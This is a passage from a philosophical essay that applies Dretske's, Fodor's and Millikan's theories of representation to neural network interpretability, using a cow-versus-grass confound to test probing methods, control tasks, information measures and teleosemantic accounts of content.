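Some correlations that hold as a matter of law also count as spurious in statistics. Bell and Wang's example is the relation between the tides and the brightness of the night. Both depend on the phase of the moon, but changing the tide would not make the night brighter. The correlation is non-causal, which is the usual statistical definition of "spurious", but it is stable enough to help predict tides. On Dretske's account, a moonlit night could carry information about the tide, because he requires lawful dependence, which two effects of a common cause can have.

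Most of the standard examples of spurious correlation in machine learning involve local mechanisms. Bell and Wang analysed 65 works on the subject and found that researchers often use criteria other than the statistical definition. These researchers ask whether a correlation is relevant to the task, whether it generalises to unseen data, whether a human would use it, or whether using it does harm. A correlation can fail any of these tests without being a coincidence, so the cases that Dretske's requirement of lawfulness settles quickly are mostly atypical of this literature.

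When a correlation depends on a local mechanism, whether a representation carries information depends on whether the mechanism may count as one of the channel conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a tree whose twelve rings mean that it was twelve years old when it died. They mean this only if the weather was normal, since a tree may not grow enough in a very bad year to add a ring. It seems reasonable to assume normal weather for a tree from a mild region, but not for one from a region with frequent droughts. Likewise, the farmers' use of pastures satisfies Dretske's later and weaker requirement that something must explain why a correlation persists. But explaining why a correlation has persisted on farms does not show that it will persist where somebody uses the network.

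### Primary and secondary representation

Dretske's 1981 book also contains a distinction that may let us identify grass as the source without first choosing the channel conditions. The blog post *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?* quotes the passage, in which Dretske returns to the doorbell example. He asks why we say that the listener hears the bell and not the button, when the listener's experience carries information about both.

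Dretske answers that the two pieces of information depend on different things. If a short circuit makes the bell ring when nobody is at the door, the experience still carries information about the bell but no longer about the button. In Dretske's terms, the experience therefore represents the bell primarily and the button only secondarily. In the post's paraphrase, a state represents B primarily and P secondarily if its information about P depends on the link between B and P while its information about B does not. A rusty button that squeaked loudly would be different, because we could hear it even if it weren't connected to the bell.

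We can run the same test on the grass unit by putting camels on grass and cows on sand. The unit still fires exactly when there is grass, but its firing no longer carries the information that there is a cow. Of the two, grass is therefore primary and the cow is at most secondary. The order is reversed for the cow-shape unit. The test distinguishes the two units even though their activations are identical throughout the first dataset.

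It also ranks grass ahead of cow whatever one decides about the channel conditions. If "only cows stand on grass" is a channel condition, the grass unit conveys "cow" secondarily, and if it isn't, the unit doesn't convey "cow" at all. This improves on the bare definition, under which the unit carries both pieces of information, without ranking them, when the backgrounds are held fixed.

Dretske's (1981) distinction between digital and analog form, in *Sensation and Perception*, is less helpful here. He says that a signal carries its most specific piece of information in digital form and everything nested in it in analog form. A speedometer needle at 43 mph carries the information that the car is going 43 mph in digital form, and the information that it is going between 25 and 49 mph in analog form. If we hold fixed that every animal on grass is a cow, "cow" is nested in "grass" in the same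 way. But on the first dataset every cow is also on grass, so each is nested in the other and neither is more specific.

To apply the test for primary representation, a researcher needs either pictures in which the link fails or knowledge of how the unit works, and the activations and labels of the first dataset provide neither. The test also compares only the candidates that somebody has proposed, so a unit that responds to the colour green would look like a grass unit until somebody tested it on a picture of a green wall.

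Each comparison of this kind can move the candidate for primary representation a step closer to the network, and Dretske saw this danger. A listener hears the bell through vibrations of the eardrum, so one could argue that the experience gives primary representation to the eardrum and only secondary representation to the bell. One of his replies is that very different sensory stimulation can produce the same experience. For example, an object looks about the same size from near and far, so the experience does not carry information about any particular pattern of stimulation.

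Dan Ryder, who works on theories of content, objects in a comment below the post that this does not exclude a disjunction of all the patterns that produce the experience. The experience indicates "one of these patterns" at least as reliably as it indicates the object. The objection seems even stronger for an image classifier, because the pixels completely determine each unit's activation. The grass unit's firing carries the information that one of a vast number of pixel patterns is present, whatever one assumes about farms. The test therefore ranks grass above cows as the unit's content, but it does not show that the unit is about grass rather than those patterns.

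A unit may also respond to both candidates. Suppose a unit fires whenever the picture contains grass or a cow shape. On the first dataset, it behaves exactly like the other two units. On the third dataset, which has 250 animals of each kind on each background, it fires for all 500 cows and for the 250 camels on grass. The probability of a cow, given that it fires, is then 2/3, and so is the probability of grass. Only "a cow or grass" has a probability of 1, and neither cow nor grass is primary. Units in real networks also have graded activations, so one would have to measure how much of the response remains when the link fails, not just whether the information survives.

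### Rules for choosing the conditions

Even if grass is primary, a researcher may want to know whether the unit's firing also conveys that there is a cow, and to answer that, the researcher does have to choose the channel conditions. This choice runs into the reference class problem in the philosophy of probability. A photograph belongs to many classes, such as the photographs in a dataset, photographs of dairy farms, and photographs taken in Mongolia, where camels graze on the steppe. The proportion of pictures with grass that also contain a cow differs from class to class, and nothing in the photograph determines which proportion is the probability that it contains a cow.

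The simplest rule is to hold the training data fixed. The data are definite, the unit acquired its connections in response to them, and Dretske himself gave learning a special role in fixing what a state represents. But under this rule, a unit that responds to a confound counts as carrying information about the concept whenever the confound has no exceptions in the data, and a careful researcher wants to exclude confounds. Jerry Fodor's objection to theories of meaning that appeal to normal conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia entry reports, also applies. He asks why a state should still mean "dog" in bad light, even if it means "dog" in good light. Similarly, even if the grass unit's firing conveys "cow" within the training data, that is no reason to call it a cow unit anywhere else.

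It is also unclear whether the rule refers to the photographs or to the process that produced them. Suppose one in 10,000 photographs of camels from some source shows the animal on grass. About 95% of datasets with 500 such photographs will then contain no camel on grass. On these datasets, the grass unit meets Dretske's standard if we hold the list of photographs fixed, but not if we hold the process fixed, because the process can produce a camel on grass.

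One could instead take the conditions in which people will use the network as the background. This suits anyone who only needs a working detector, and it is close to the criterion that a correlation should generalise to unseen data. In a milking parlour that only cows ever enter, a motion sensor carries the information that a cow has come in, even though a camel would also set it off. But if the farmer sells the sensor to a zoo, it stops carrying this information, although the sensor itself hasn't changed. The conditions of use could also be those of one farm this year or of every farm for the next ten years, so the reference class problem returns.

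A high success rate in use also doesn't remove the need to choose the background conditions. Vandenburgh points out that if 2% of patients have a disease, a model that rarely gives a positive diagnosis will usually be right, even if its outputs have little or no connection to who is ill. A model that never gave a positive diagnosis would be right 98% of the time but would carry no information about the disease, either on Dretske's definition or as measured by mutual information.

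Vandenburgh prefers a rule from the theory of knowledge, based on nearby possibilities. On this view, a person knows something only if their belief could not easily have been false. If a clock has stopped at 8:14, someone who looks at it at exactly 8:14 gets the right time, but they could easily have looked a few minutes later and been wrong. Vandenburgh argues that a classifier gives its users knowledge only if it also works well in nearby possibilities and relies on the right features. The Covid detector relies partly on how the patient is positioned, so it is right partly by luck.

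Vandenburgh's argument is about what users know, but we can also apply the rule to a unit's firing. A camel on grass or an empty meadow could easily occur, so both are relevant alternatives, while a demon who tampers with the pixels is not. The rule also gives the same result as Dretske's account for the twins, because Johnny could easily have come home early. I think it is the best of these rules, but it doesn't remove the reference class problem. How near the papier-mâché barns are depends on whether we consider Henry's road, his district or the whole country. Similarly, a camel on grass is a remote possibility on a Welsh farm but not in Mongolia.

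Because Scarantino makes information relative to background data, he doesn't have to find the one correct set of conditions. He uses an example from the statistician I. J. Good to show how much can depend on these data. Suppose we know that we live in one of two worlds, each with a million birds that are not crows. One also has 100 crows, all black, and the other has 1,000 black crows and a white one. Seeing a black crow is about ten times as likely in the world with the white crow, so it is evidence against the hypothesis that all crows are black. Given some other background data, the same observation supports the hypothesis.

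Anyone who claims that the grass unit carries information about cows would then have to state the assumption that only cows stand on grass. But a researcher testing whether grass explains a unit's correlation with cows can't treat this assumption as part of the background, because that would settle the question in advance. The researcher can still hold fixed other features of the training distribution, such as camera type and image resolution, as long as they are not suspected confounds.

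## What does a probe's accuracy show?

Researchers who claim that a layer carries information about cows usually can't point to a single unit that does, so they cite a probe's accuracy on new examples as evidence. Since 2019, critics have asked how much of this accuracy comes from the network and how much from the probe, and they have proposed several corrections. These corrections help answer that question, but they don't show whether the activations track the concept or a confound.

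### How a linear probe works

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict parts of speech from ELMo, a language model that gives each word a vector that also depends on the rest of the sentence. They ran labelled sentences through ELMo and recorded the vector h for each word at one layer. ELMo itself did not change after that. A linear probe multiplies h by a matrix A and adds a vector b, which yields one score z for each of the 45 possible tags, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

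q(c | h) = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_k), where z = Ah + b.

Training adjusts A and b to reduce the cross-entropy loss, −log₂ q(correct tag | h), averaged over the training words. If the probe gives the correct tag a probability of 1, the loss on that word is 0 bits; at 0.5 it is 1 bit, and at 0.1 it is about 3.3 bits. The researcher then tests the probe on sentences not used in training, computing either its average loss or its accuracy, which is the share of words for which it gives the correct tag the highest probability.

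Accuracy is the coarser of these two measures. Suppose two probes read only the grass unit on the second dataset, where 475 cows and 25 camels stand on grass and the numbers are reversed on sand. When the unit fires, one probe gives "cow" a probability of 0.95 and the other gives it 0.99. When the unit doesn't fire, each probe gives "camel" the probability it gave "cow" before. Both are right on 95% of the pictures, but the average loss is about 0.29 bits for the first probe and 0.35 for the second, which is overconfident on the 50 pictures that both get wrong.

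### From cross-entropy to mutual information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proposed that the purpose of probing is to estimate mutual information. Let C be the label and U the list of activations at a layer. If p stands for the true probabilities of the labels given the activations, and q for the probe's, then the probe's expected loss is

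H_q(C|U) = H(C|U) + E[KL(p‖q)].

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. Since it is never negative, the loss is at least as large as the uncertainty that really remains, and therefore

I(C;U) ≥ H(C) − H_q(C|U).

For the two probes on the grass unit, H(C) is 1 bit, so the bounds are 0.71 and 0.65 bits. The first is exact because that probe's probabilities are the true ones. The loss on a finite test set only estimates the expected loss, so the bound can be slightly wrong. A poor score also doesn't show that the information is absent, since the probe may have been too weak to extract it.

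The best probe gives the tightest bound on how much information a representation carries about a concept, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the most accurate probe available, however complex. This contradicts the usual preference for simple probes.

### The data processing inequality

The same theory has an awkward consequence for probing. The data processing inequality states that for any function f of an input X,

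I(C;X) ≥ I(C;f(X)).

Since a layer is a function of the input, it can't hold more information about cows than the pixels do. Pimentel and colleagues add that it usually doesn't hold less. If no two inputs produce exactly the same activations, one could in principle recover the input from the activations, so the layer holds as much information about cows as the pixels do. They consider this assumption mild because two long lists of real numbers almost never match exactly, even when drawn at random.

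Nothing in this argument depends on training. A network with random weights that keeps its inputs distinct has exactly as much information about cows as a trained one. A perfect probe would therefore show how well one can identify cows from pixels, which is a fact about photographs and not about the network. Pimentel and colleagues draw the corresponding conclusion about language. (A single unit is different, since it takes few values and discards most of the input. How much information it retains does depend on the network's weights.)

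Their experiments compared BERT, a language model whose word vectors depend on the sentence, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. They trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. For parts of speech, BERT yielded more information than fastText in only five of eleven languages. The largest gain was in Korean, where 0.33 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and 0.60 with fastText. In Turkish, BERT did worse by 0.13 bits. In theory, BERT's vectors carry at least as much information as fastText's, because one can work out the word from BERT's vector and then look up its fastText vector. But a probe with limited training data may fail to learn how to extract that information.

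### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang had already noticed in 2019 that a powerful enough probe can learn any task from a representation that preserves its input. They asked whether a successful probe shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. To find out, they designed control tasks. For each word in the vocabulary, they drew one of the 45 tags at random and attached it to every occurrence of that word. Grammar is no help with such a task, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They then defined

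selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, default size | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, much smaller | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the default probe with a hidden layer can memorise random tags nearly as well as it predicts real ones. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo.

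Selectivity and accuracy also ranked ELMo's layers differently. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on recognising the word itself. Since "the" is always an article, a probe can tag it correctly without any information about grammar. Word identity is in effect a confound here, and the control task was designed to test for it.

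Pimentel and colleagues objected that selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity seems to mislead. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on a control task, only about 20 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must be due to the probe alone.

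### Usable information and description length

Both sides of this dispute wanted a measure of how easily one can extract the information. Xu and colleagues (2020) proposed what Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, describes as mutual information relative to a family of decoders. If V is the family, such as all linear probes, the usable information is

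I_V(U→C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C|U),

where H_V(C|U) is the lowest average loss that any decoder in V can achieve with the activations, and H_V(C) is the lowest it can achieve without them. If V contains every possible decoder, this is ordinary mutual information.

Processing can increase usable information. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two pixels is bright, and all four combinations are equally common. The two pixels together determine the label, so they have 1 bit of mutual information with it. But no linear probe on the pixels can do better than guessing, so the usable information for linear probes is zero. If a later layer has a unit that fires when exactly one pixel is bright, a linear probe on that layer can obtain the full bit. A network can learn to make information accessible in this way.

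*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how briefly one could transmit the labels to somebody who already has the activations. In one version, the sender transmits the first block of labels without any compression. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, and so on. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ qᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | activations),

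where t₁ is the size of the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and qᵢ is the probe after training on the first i blocks. A probe that needs many examples makes poor predictions for a long time, so the code is long even if the final accuracy is high. The paper tested a probe with two hidden layers whose default settings Hewitt and Liang had found to have low selectivity, and it claims that description length, unlike selectivity, doesn't require a search for suitable settings.

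*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) also accounts for how much data the probe has. Its measure does not obey the data processing inequality. With very little data, BERT's long vectors can make less information available than a simple table of how common each label is.

### Measures for single neurons

Recent work on single neurons dispenses with the probe. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, studied TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables, using the records of emergency patients. Their concepts were diagnostic codes. For each concept, they calculated the fraction of neurons that had at least as much mutual information with it as a given neuron. The negative logarithm of that fraction is the neuron's surprisal for the concept, and its selectivity is

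selectivity = surprisal for this concept / sum of its surprisals for all listed concepts.

A neuron that stands out for only one diagnosis has a "selectivity" near 1. The term has a different meaning here than it does for control tasks.

For each of four prediction tasks, Knauer and Rodner picked the neuron and concept with the best combination of the two measures. The result was statistically significant in two of the tasks, and no neuron's selectivity exceeded 0.73. The clearest case was a neuron associated with congenital malformations. Among patients with that diagnosis, however, the three inputs most informative about the neuron's activation were intensive care admissions in the past year, heart rate and hypothyroidism. It is far from clear that a neuron that follows these inputs is about malformations.

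Their significance test relied on strong independence assumptions. *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) later replaced it with a permutation test, which repeatedly reassigns the diagnoses to patients at random and counts how often the reshuffled data give values as high as the real ones. *ConceptTracer* also based selectivity on normalised mutual information instead of surprisal. Fewer than 1% of the neurons were significantly associated with specific concepts.

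### Comparison with random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that predicted the emotional content. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability researchers make similar false discoveries, and they call for statistical safeguards. One of these is to repeat the whole analysis on B copies of the network with random weights and to calculate

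p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

One experiment used 1,000 sentences to compare linear probes for the sentiment of film reviews on trained BERT and on 20 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained network beat random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. In a second experiment, on parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better. In a third, on the coordinates of places, probes on the trained network did better than those on the random copies by the final layers.

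With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21 (about 0.048), so a layer passes at the usual 5% level only if it outperforms every copy. BERT may therefore still have learned something about sentiment despite this result, and the trained network's advantage did grow in the later layers. But the result does show that above-chance accuracy is weak evidence of learning. This is less surprising given the data processing inequality, since random weights can preserve the input's information and a linear probe can apparently read some of it.

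### How a confounded unit passes

Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity on a control task indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". The grass unit is a counterexample. The table gives the unit's result on each test for the first dataset, which has 500 cows on grass and 500 camels on sand.

| Test | Grass unit, for the label "cow" |
|---|---|
| Control task with random labels | 100% on real labels and about 50% on random ones, the largest gap possible |
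| Usable information for linear probes | 1 bit, the maximum |
| Description length | Little more than the cost of the first block, against 1,000 bits without the unit |
| Selectivity among listed concepts | 1, if the other concepts on the list are unrelated to the animal and the background |
| Random networks | Passes, unless a random unit happens to separate the pictures as well |

The cow-shape unit gets the same results because its activations are the same. The tests all check whether the accuracy comes from the probe's own learning or from chance. On this dataset the probe has almost nothing to learn, and the sample is too large for the correlation to be due to chance. Méloux and colleagues describe the comparison with random networks as a very low bar. They say the deeper problem arises because many different explanations can fit the same activations.

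Researchers can adapt some of these tests to a confound they already suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's reasoning will work when inserted into the model. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could succeed just by detecting a state's position. The paper therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in its main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so they were detecting more than position.

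We can do the same with the animals by shuffling "cow" and "camel" among pictures with the same background. On the second dataset, a probe on the grass unit is about 95% accurate with either the real or the shuffled labels, so its selectivity is zero. The accuracy of a probe on the cow-shape unit drops from 100% to about 90.5%. The control distinguishes the grass unit from the cow-shape unit only because somebody thought to control for the background and the dataset contains 50 exceptions. On the first dataset, shuffling within a background changes no labels, so both units have a selectivity of zero.

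The list of concepts in the single-neuron measures has the same limitation. If we add "grass" to it and use the version of selectivity from *ConceptTracer*, the grass unit's selectivity on the second dataset is about 0.58 for "grass" and 0.42 for "cow", and the cow-shape unit's values are reversed. On the first dataset, both units have a selectivity of 0.5 for each concept. If "grass" is not on the list, the measure can't reveal it as the source. Knauer and colleagues acknowledge that selectivity considers only the listed concepts.

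A probe can also introduce a confound. A layer may contain both a cow-shape unit and a grass unit, and training a probe on the first dataset doesn't favor either one. The direction the probe finds may then stop carrying information about cows when the background changes, even though the layer still carries it. *Bird's Eye* (2021) reports the objection that trained probes often rely on spurious heuristics specific to their training set.

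### Average information and the content of one signal

Accuracy, cross-entropy and mutual information are averages over many inputs, whereas Dretske wanted to know the content of a particular signal. Harding explains that mutual information cannot measure that content, because a single activation is a constant, and a constant has no mutual information with anything. Harding therefore defines the information in a single activation relative to a probe, as the negative entropy of the probe's prediction, so a more confident prediction means more information.

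On Harding's definition, the amount of information a firing carries about the animal doesn't depend on whether the probe's prediction is right. When the grass unit fires at a camel in the second dataset, the better of our two probes gives "cow" a probability of 0.95, just as it does when the unit fires at a cow, so the two firings carry the same amount of information. Neither firing carries, in Dretske's sense, the information that there is a cow.

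A probe's accuracy doesn't determine what information a single signal carries in Dretske's sense. Suppose a graded unit is strongly active for 450 cows, silent for 450 camels, and weakly active for the other 50 cows and 50 camels. The best probe on this unit is right 95% of the time, the same as the best probe on the grass unit in the second dataset. But if we hold the dataset fixed, the graded unit carries the information that there is a cow for 450 pictures, and the grass unit never does. Their mutual information differs (0.9 bits against 0.71), but mutual information doesn't determine what a single signal carries either. If the graded unit were weakly active for 143 cows and 143 camels, its mutual information would also be about 0.71 bits, and it would still carry the information that there is a cow for 357 pictures.

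A probe's test score therefore estimates how much information, on average, a probe of that kind can extract about the label from that layer, on inputs from that distribution. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) distinguishes this dataset-wide score from the value a probe gives for one prompt. The probability q(c | h) that a probe assigns on one input is closer to what Dretske had in mind, because it estimates the conditional probability in his definition. But the softmax function never yields exactly 1, and no finite test can show that the true probability is 1. If a unit fires at 500 randomly chosen pictures and all of them contain cows, its true error rate could still be 0.6%, since a unit with that error rate would produce such a run about one time in twenty.

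## What makes an activation about one thing when it correlates with several?

Even if a researcher could show that a cow is present whenever a unit fires, the firing would also carry much other information, and none of it could be false. Anyone who says "this unit represents cows" singles out one piece of that information and implies that the unit can misrepresent, for example by firing at a camel. A theory of representation therefore needs something beyond information to explain why the unit represents cows in particular and how it can misrepresent.

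### The disjunction problem

*Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (Fodor, 1984) gives the best-known form of this difficulty. Suppose that things of kind S cause an internal state R, and that things of another kind, T, sometimes cause it too. We would like to say that R means S and is wrong when a T causes it. But if content depends on correlation alone, R correlates better with "S or T" than with either of them. R therefore means "S or T" and is correct when a T causes it, and the same reasoning makes every other apparent error correct too.

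In the second dataset, 475 cows and 25 camels stand on grass. When the grass unit fires, the probability of "cow" is 0.95 and the probability of "a cow, or a camel on grass" is 1. This disjunction doesn't look contrived, because here it just amounts to an animal on grass, but "a cow or a plywood cow", which fits the cow-shape unit, does look contrived. The probabilities don't distinguish ordinary properties from contrived ones.

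Lowering Dretske's threshold to 0.9 would make error possible, since the firing would then carry the information that there is a cow even when the animal is a camel. But it would still carry the information that there is grass, and we would have no reason to say it is about the cow rather than the grass.

The problem also arises without mistakes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal theories, someone who hears "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" may think of dogs. The question causes this thought, which is about dogs rather than the question.

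### Dretske's learning period

Dretske's first answer, in his 1981 book, was that learning determines content. He compares mental states to the symbols on a map. A patch of blue ink means water because mapmakers use it to carry that information, and it still means water when a careless mapmaker puts it in the wrong place. A brain state gets its meaning in a similar way when a teacher shows a child birds and other things, and corrects the child's mistakes, until the state responds to the information that something is a bird. If the child later says "bird" at the sight of an aeroplane, the state has occurred without the information it developed to carry, and the child has a false belief.

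By a law of nature, everything that a child learns to call "water" contains oxygen atoms, so every positive example also carries the information that there is oxygen. Dretske asks why the child has not acquired the concept of oxygen instead. He answers that we can test the child with rust and air, which contain oxygen but are not water. The child does not call them "water", so the properties that cause the child's response are not the ones that carry the information about oxygen.

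We can test the grass unit in the same way. A cow on a beach corresponds to the rust, because it has the candidate property, being a cow, without the grass that accompanied cows in training. The unit does not fire, so it has not become sensitive to cows. Its content is therefore "grass", and it is correct when it fires at a camel on grass.

An empty meadow is a less decisive test. The grass unit fires at the meadow, but the child also called the aeroplane a bird, and Dretske counts that as a mistake, not as evidence that the child's concept covers aeroplanes. A response to something new can thus be an error or a sign of a broader concept. Failing to respond is better evidence, but it isn't conclusive, since a child who doesn't recognise a penguin may still have the concept of a bird.

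Fodor called Dretske's proposal "ingenious but hopeless". One of his objections is that when people learn a concept, no clear moment separates learning it from using it. This objection matters less for artificial networks, because developers stop changing the weights at a definite point, even if they sometimes resume later.

His main objection concerns what would have happened during the learning period. Suppose a trainee learns to produce R in response to all Ss and nothing else, and some time after training ends, a T causes R. Dretske wants this to be an error. But if a T had turned up during training, it would have caused R then too, so training established a correlation between R and "S or T".

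Dretske can't easily dismiss this appeal to what would have happened, because he makes it himself. Fodor reports that Dretske considers a planet with both water and XYZ, an imaginary liquid that looks just like water. Dretske holds that if someone there learns the concept "water" only from samples of XYZ, the concept still covers both liquids.

Dretske could reply that the teacher would have corrected a response to a T, but Fodor thinks neither of them can accept this. Content would then depend on what the teacher intends to reward, and a theory meant to explain how mental states can be about things can't start from somebody's intentions.

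Fodor's objection still applies to a network when the data contain no exceptions, even though the training procedure makes the corrections automatically and so seems to remove the intentions. If the first dataset had contained a camel on grass labelled "camel", training would have weakened the connection between the grass unit and the answer "cow". But the dataset does not determine what label that picture would have had. Suppose two researchers train identical copies of a network on the first dataset, one hoping for a cow detector and the other for a grass detector. They give every picture the same label, so the corrections and the finished networks are identical. The researchers would have labelled a camel on grass differently, but only because they had different intentions.

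### Indicator functions and gradient descent

In 1986 and 1988 Dretske tried to base content on functions. Fodor's paper shows why this is attractive. A thermometer's column depends on the air temperature and on other conditions, such as the vacuum in the tube, but it represents the temperature because the thermometer is for measuring temperature. The diameter of a coin in someone's pocket depends on both the air temperature and the person's body temperature. Since the coin isn't for measuring anything, there is no reason to say that it represents one rather than the other.

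Thermometers get their function from the people who make them, but a function doesn't require a designer. The heart both pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, and only the pumping explains why selection preserved hearts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, most philosophers who base content on functions understand a thing's function as the effect for which selection preserved things of its kind. Such theories, known as teleosemantics, allow for error because a thing keeps its function even when it fails to perform it, as a stopped heart does. The selection need not be evolutionary. Dretske appeals to conditioning, and Justin Garson argues that a process can count as selection if it merely retains some things and not others.

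On Dretske's later account, a state represents C if learning recruited it to cause some movement because it indicates C. A state indicates C if, under the channel conditions, the probability of C given that state is 1. According to Stich's summary, conditioning creates a causal link between an internal state and a movement because the state indicates something, and indicating that thing then becomes the state's function.

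Gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, is similar. It calculates how a small change in each connection would affect the loss, and changes the connection in the direction that reduces it. Suppose a classifier gives "cow" the probability

p = σ(a·g + b·s + c).

Here, g is 1 when the grass unit fires and 0 when it doesn't, and s is defined the same way for the cow-shape unit. The numbers a and b are the strengths of the two units' connections to the answer, c is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The label y is 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel. Each step changes a in proportion to the average of (y − p)g over all pictures, and b in proportion to the average of (y − p)s.

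If a, b and c all start at zero, p is 0.5 for every picture. On the first dataset, both averages are then 0.25, and because g and s are equal on every picture, the two connections stay equally strong however long training lasts. On the second dataset, the average is 0.225 for the grass unit and 0.25 for the cow-shape unit. On the third, which has 250 animals of each kind on each background, it is 0 for the grass unit and 0.25 for the cow-shape unit. At this first step, every cow on grass strengthens the grass unit's connection and every camel on grass weakens it, so the connection grows because the unit's firing correlates with cows.

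This seems to give the grass unit the function of indicating cows. On the first dataset, it does indicate cows if we hold the backgrounds fixed, so its firing at a camel after training would be an error. On the second dataset, it never indicates cows, so training can't have recruited it to do that. It does indicate grass, so of the two, only "grass" can be its content. Adding a few exceptions to the training data would therefore turn the unit's later errors into correct representations. This odd result comes from Dretske's strict standard. Fodor doubted that real learning often meets that standard, because a state would have to be perfectly reliable throughout the learning.

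Dretske saw a problem even for a state that does meet it. Some marine bacteria contain magnetosomes, tiny magnets that pull them down towards sediment without oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. The magnetosomes are then in error if their function is to indicate oxygen-free conditions, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field. They indicate oxygen-free conditions by indicating the direction of the field, just as the grass unit on the first dataset indicates cows by indicating grass.

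Dretske's 1986 solution required the creature to be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing, so that no fixed list of nearer causes, such as magnetic fields, could be the content. Barry Loewer objected that the list is complete when the creature dies, because its learning ends then. A network's training ends too, and our grass unit never had more than one way of detecting cows. Dretske later gave up this requirement for content in general. In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues that attempting to combine correlation with function fails, although he thinks parts of the failure point towards a better theory.

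### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own theory doesn't use history. A fox in poor light may make someone think "dog", but only because dogs make them think "dog". If dogs stopped having this effect, foxes would stop too, but dogs could still have it if foxes didn't. Fodor proposes that R means X if it is a law that Xs cause R, and if everything else that causes R does so only because Xs do, and not the other way round. The dependence must hold at the time in question, which excludes cases like Pavlov's dog, where a bell causes salivation only because food did so earlier.

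If farmers moved all their cows onto sand, cows would no longer make the grass unit fire, but grass still would. If grass stopped making the unit fire, cows on grass would stop making it fire too. Cows make the unit fire only because grass does, and not the reverse, so the unit means "grass". This conclusion agrees with Dretske's test for primary representation and holds whichever dataset the unit was trained on.

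The same reasoning can suggest that the unit means a pixel pattern rather than grass. If grass came to look different, it would no longer make the unit fire, but the old pixel patterns still would. One could reply that grass produces countless patterns, and that the unit's response to grass doesn't depend on any single one. But the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on causal theories argues that there may then be no basic law on which all the others depend, in which case the theory gives the unit no content.

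Another objection is that someone with a microelectrode could produce almost any brain state directly, whether or not dogs exist. Researchers can likewise set a unit in a network to any value, and their ability to do so doesn't depend on grass. Taken literally, Fodor's condition then implies that the unit means nothing. Critics also ask why the effect of foxes should depend on that of dogs unless the state already means "dog". This worry is less serious for the grass unit, because we can explain the dependence without mentioning meaning, by saying that the unit responds to grass and cows stand on grass.

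### The user of a signal and its cause

Ruth Millikan argues that a signal's content depends on its consumer, which is whatever uses the signal. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger, so the splash means danger. *Teleosemantics*, a chapter in *How Biology Shapes Philosophy*, treats monkeys' alarm calls the same way. Monkeys that hear a leopard alarm run into the trees, so the call is true when doing so would help them survive. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things. This fed its ancestors only when the thing was food, so Millikan says the frog's visual state means "frog food".

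In our classifier, the consumer is the part that turns the unit's firing into the answer "cow". This answer reduced the loss only when the picture contained a cow, so on Millikan's theory the grass unit represents cows. She doesn't require a perfect correlation, so the unit can represent cows even after training on the second dataset, in which case it misrepresented 25 camels during training. In a later test on the third dataset, 250 of its 500 firings are errors if it represents cows, and none are if it represents grass.

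The unit can't always have been wrong, though, because past successes have to explain why training kept it. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, regards this kind of limit as a major consideration against the theories of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan. For instance, if objects have no colours, our colour experiences may misrepresent the world in the same way every time.

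Paul Pietroski invented a case much like the grass unit. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb a hill every morning to see something red. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the climbers avoid them. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means that there are fewer snorf this way, even if the kimu have never seen a snorf and would join a group of snorf around a red flag. Pietroski finds this implausible and thinks the state means "red".

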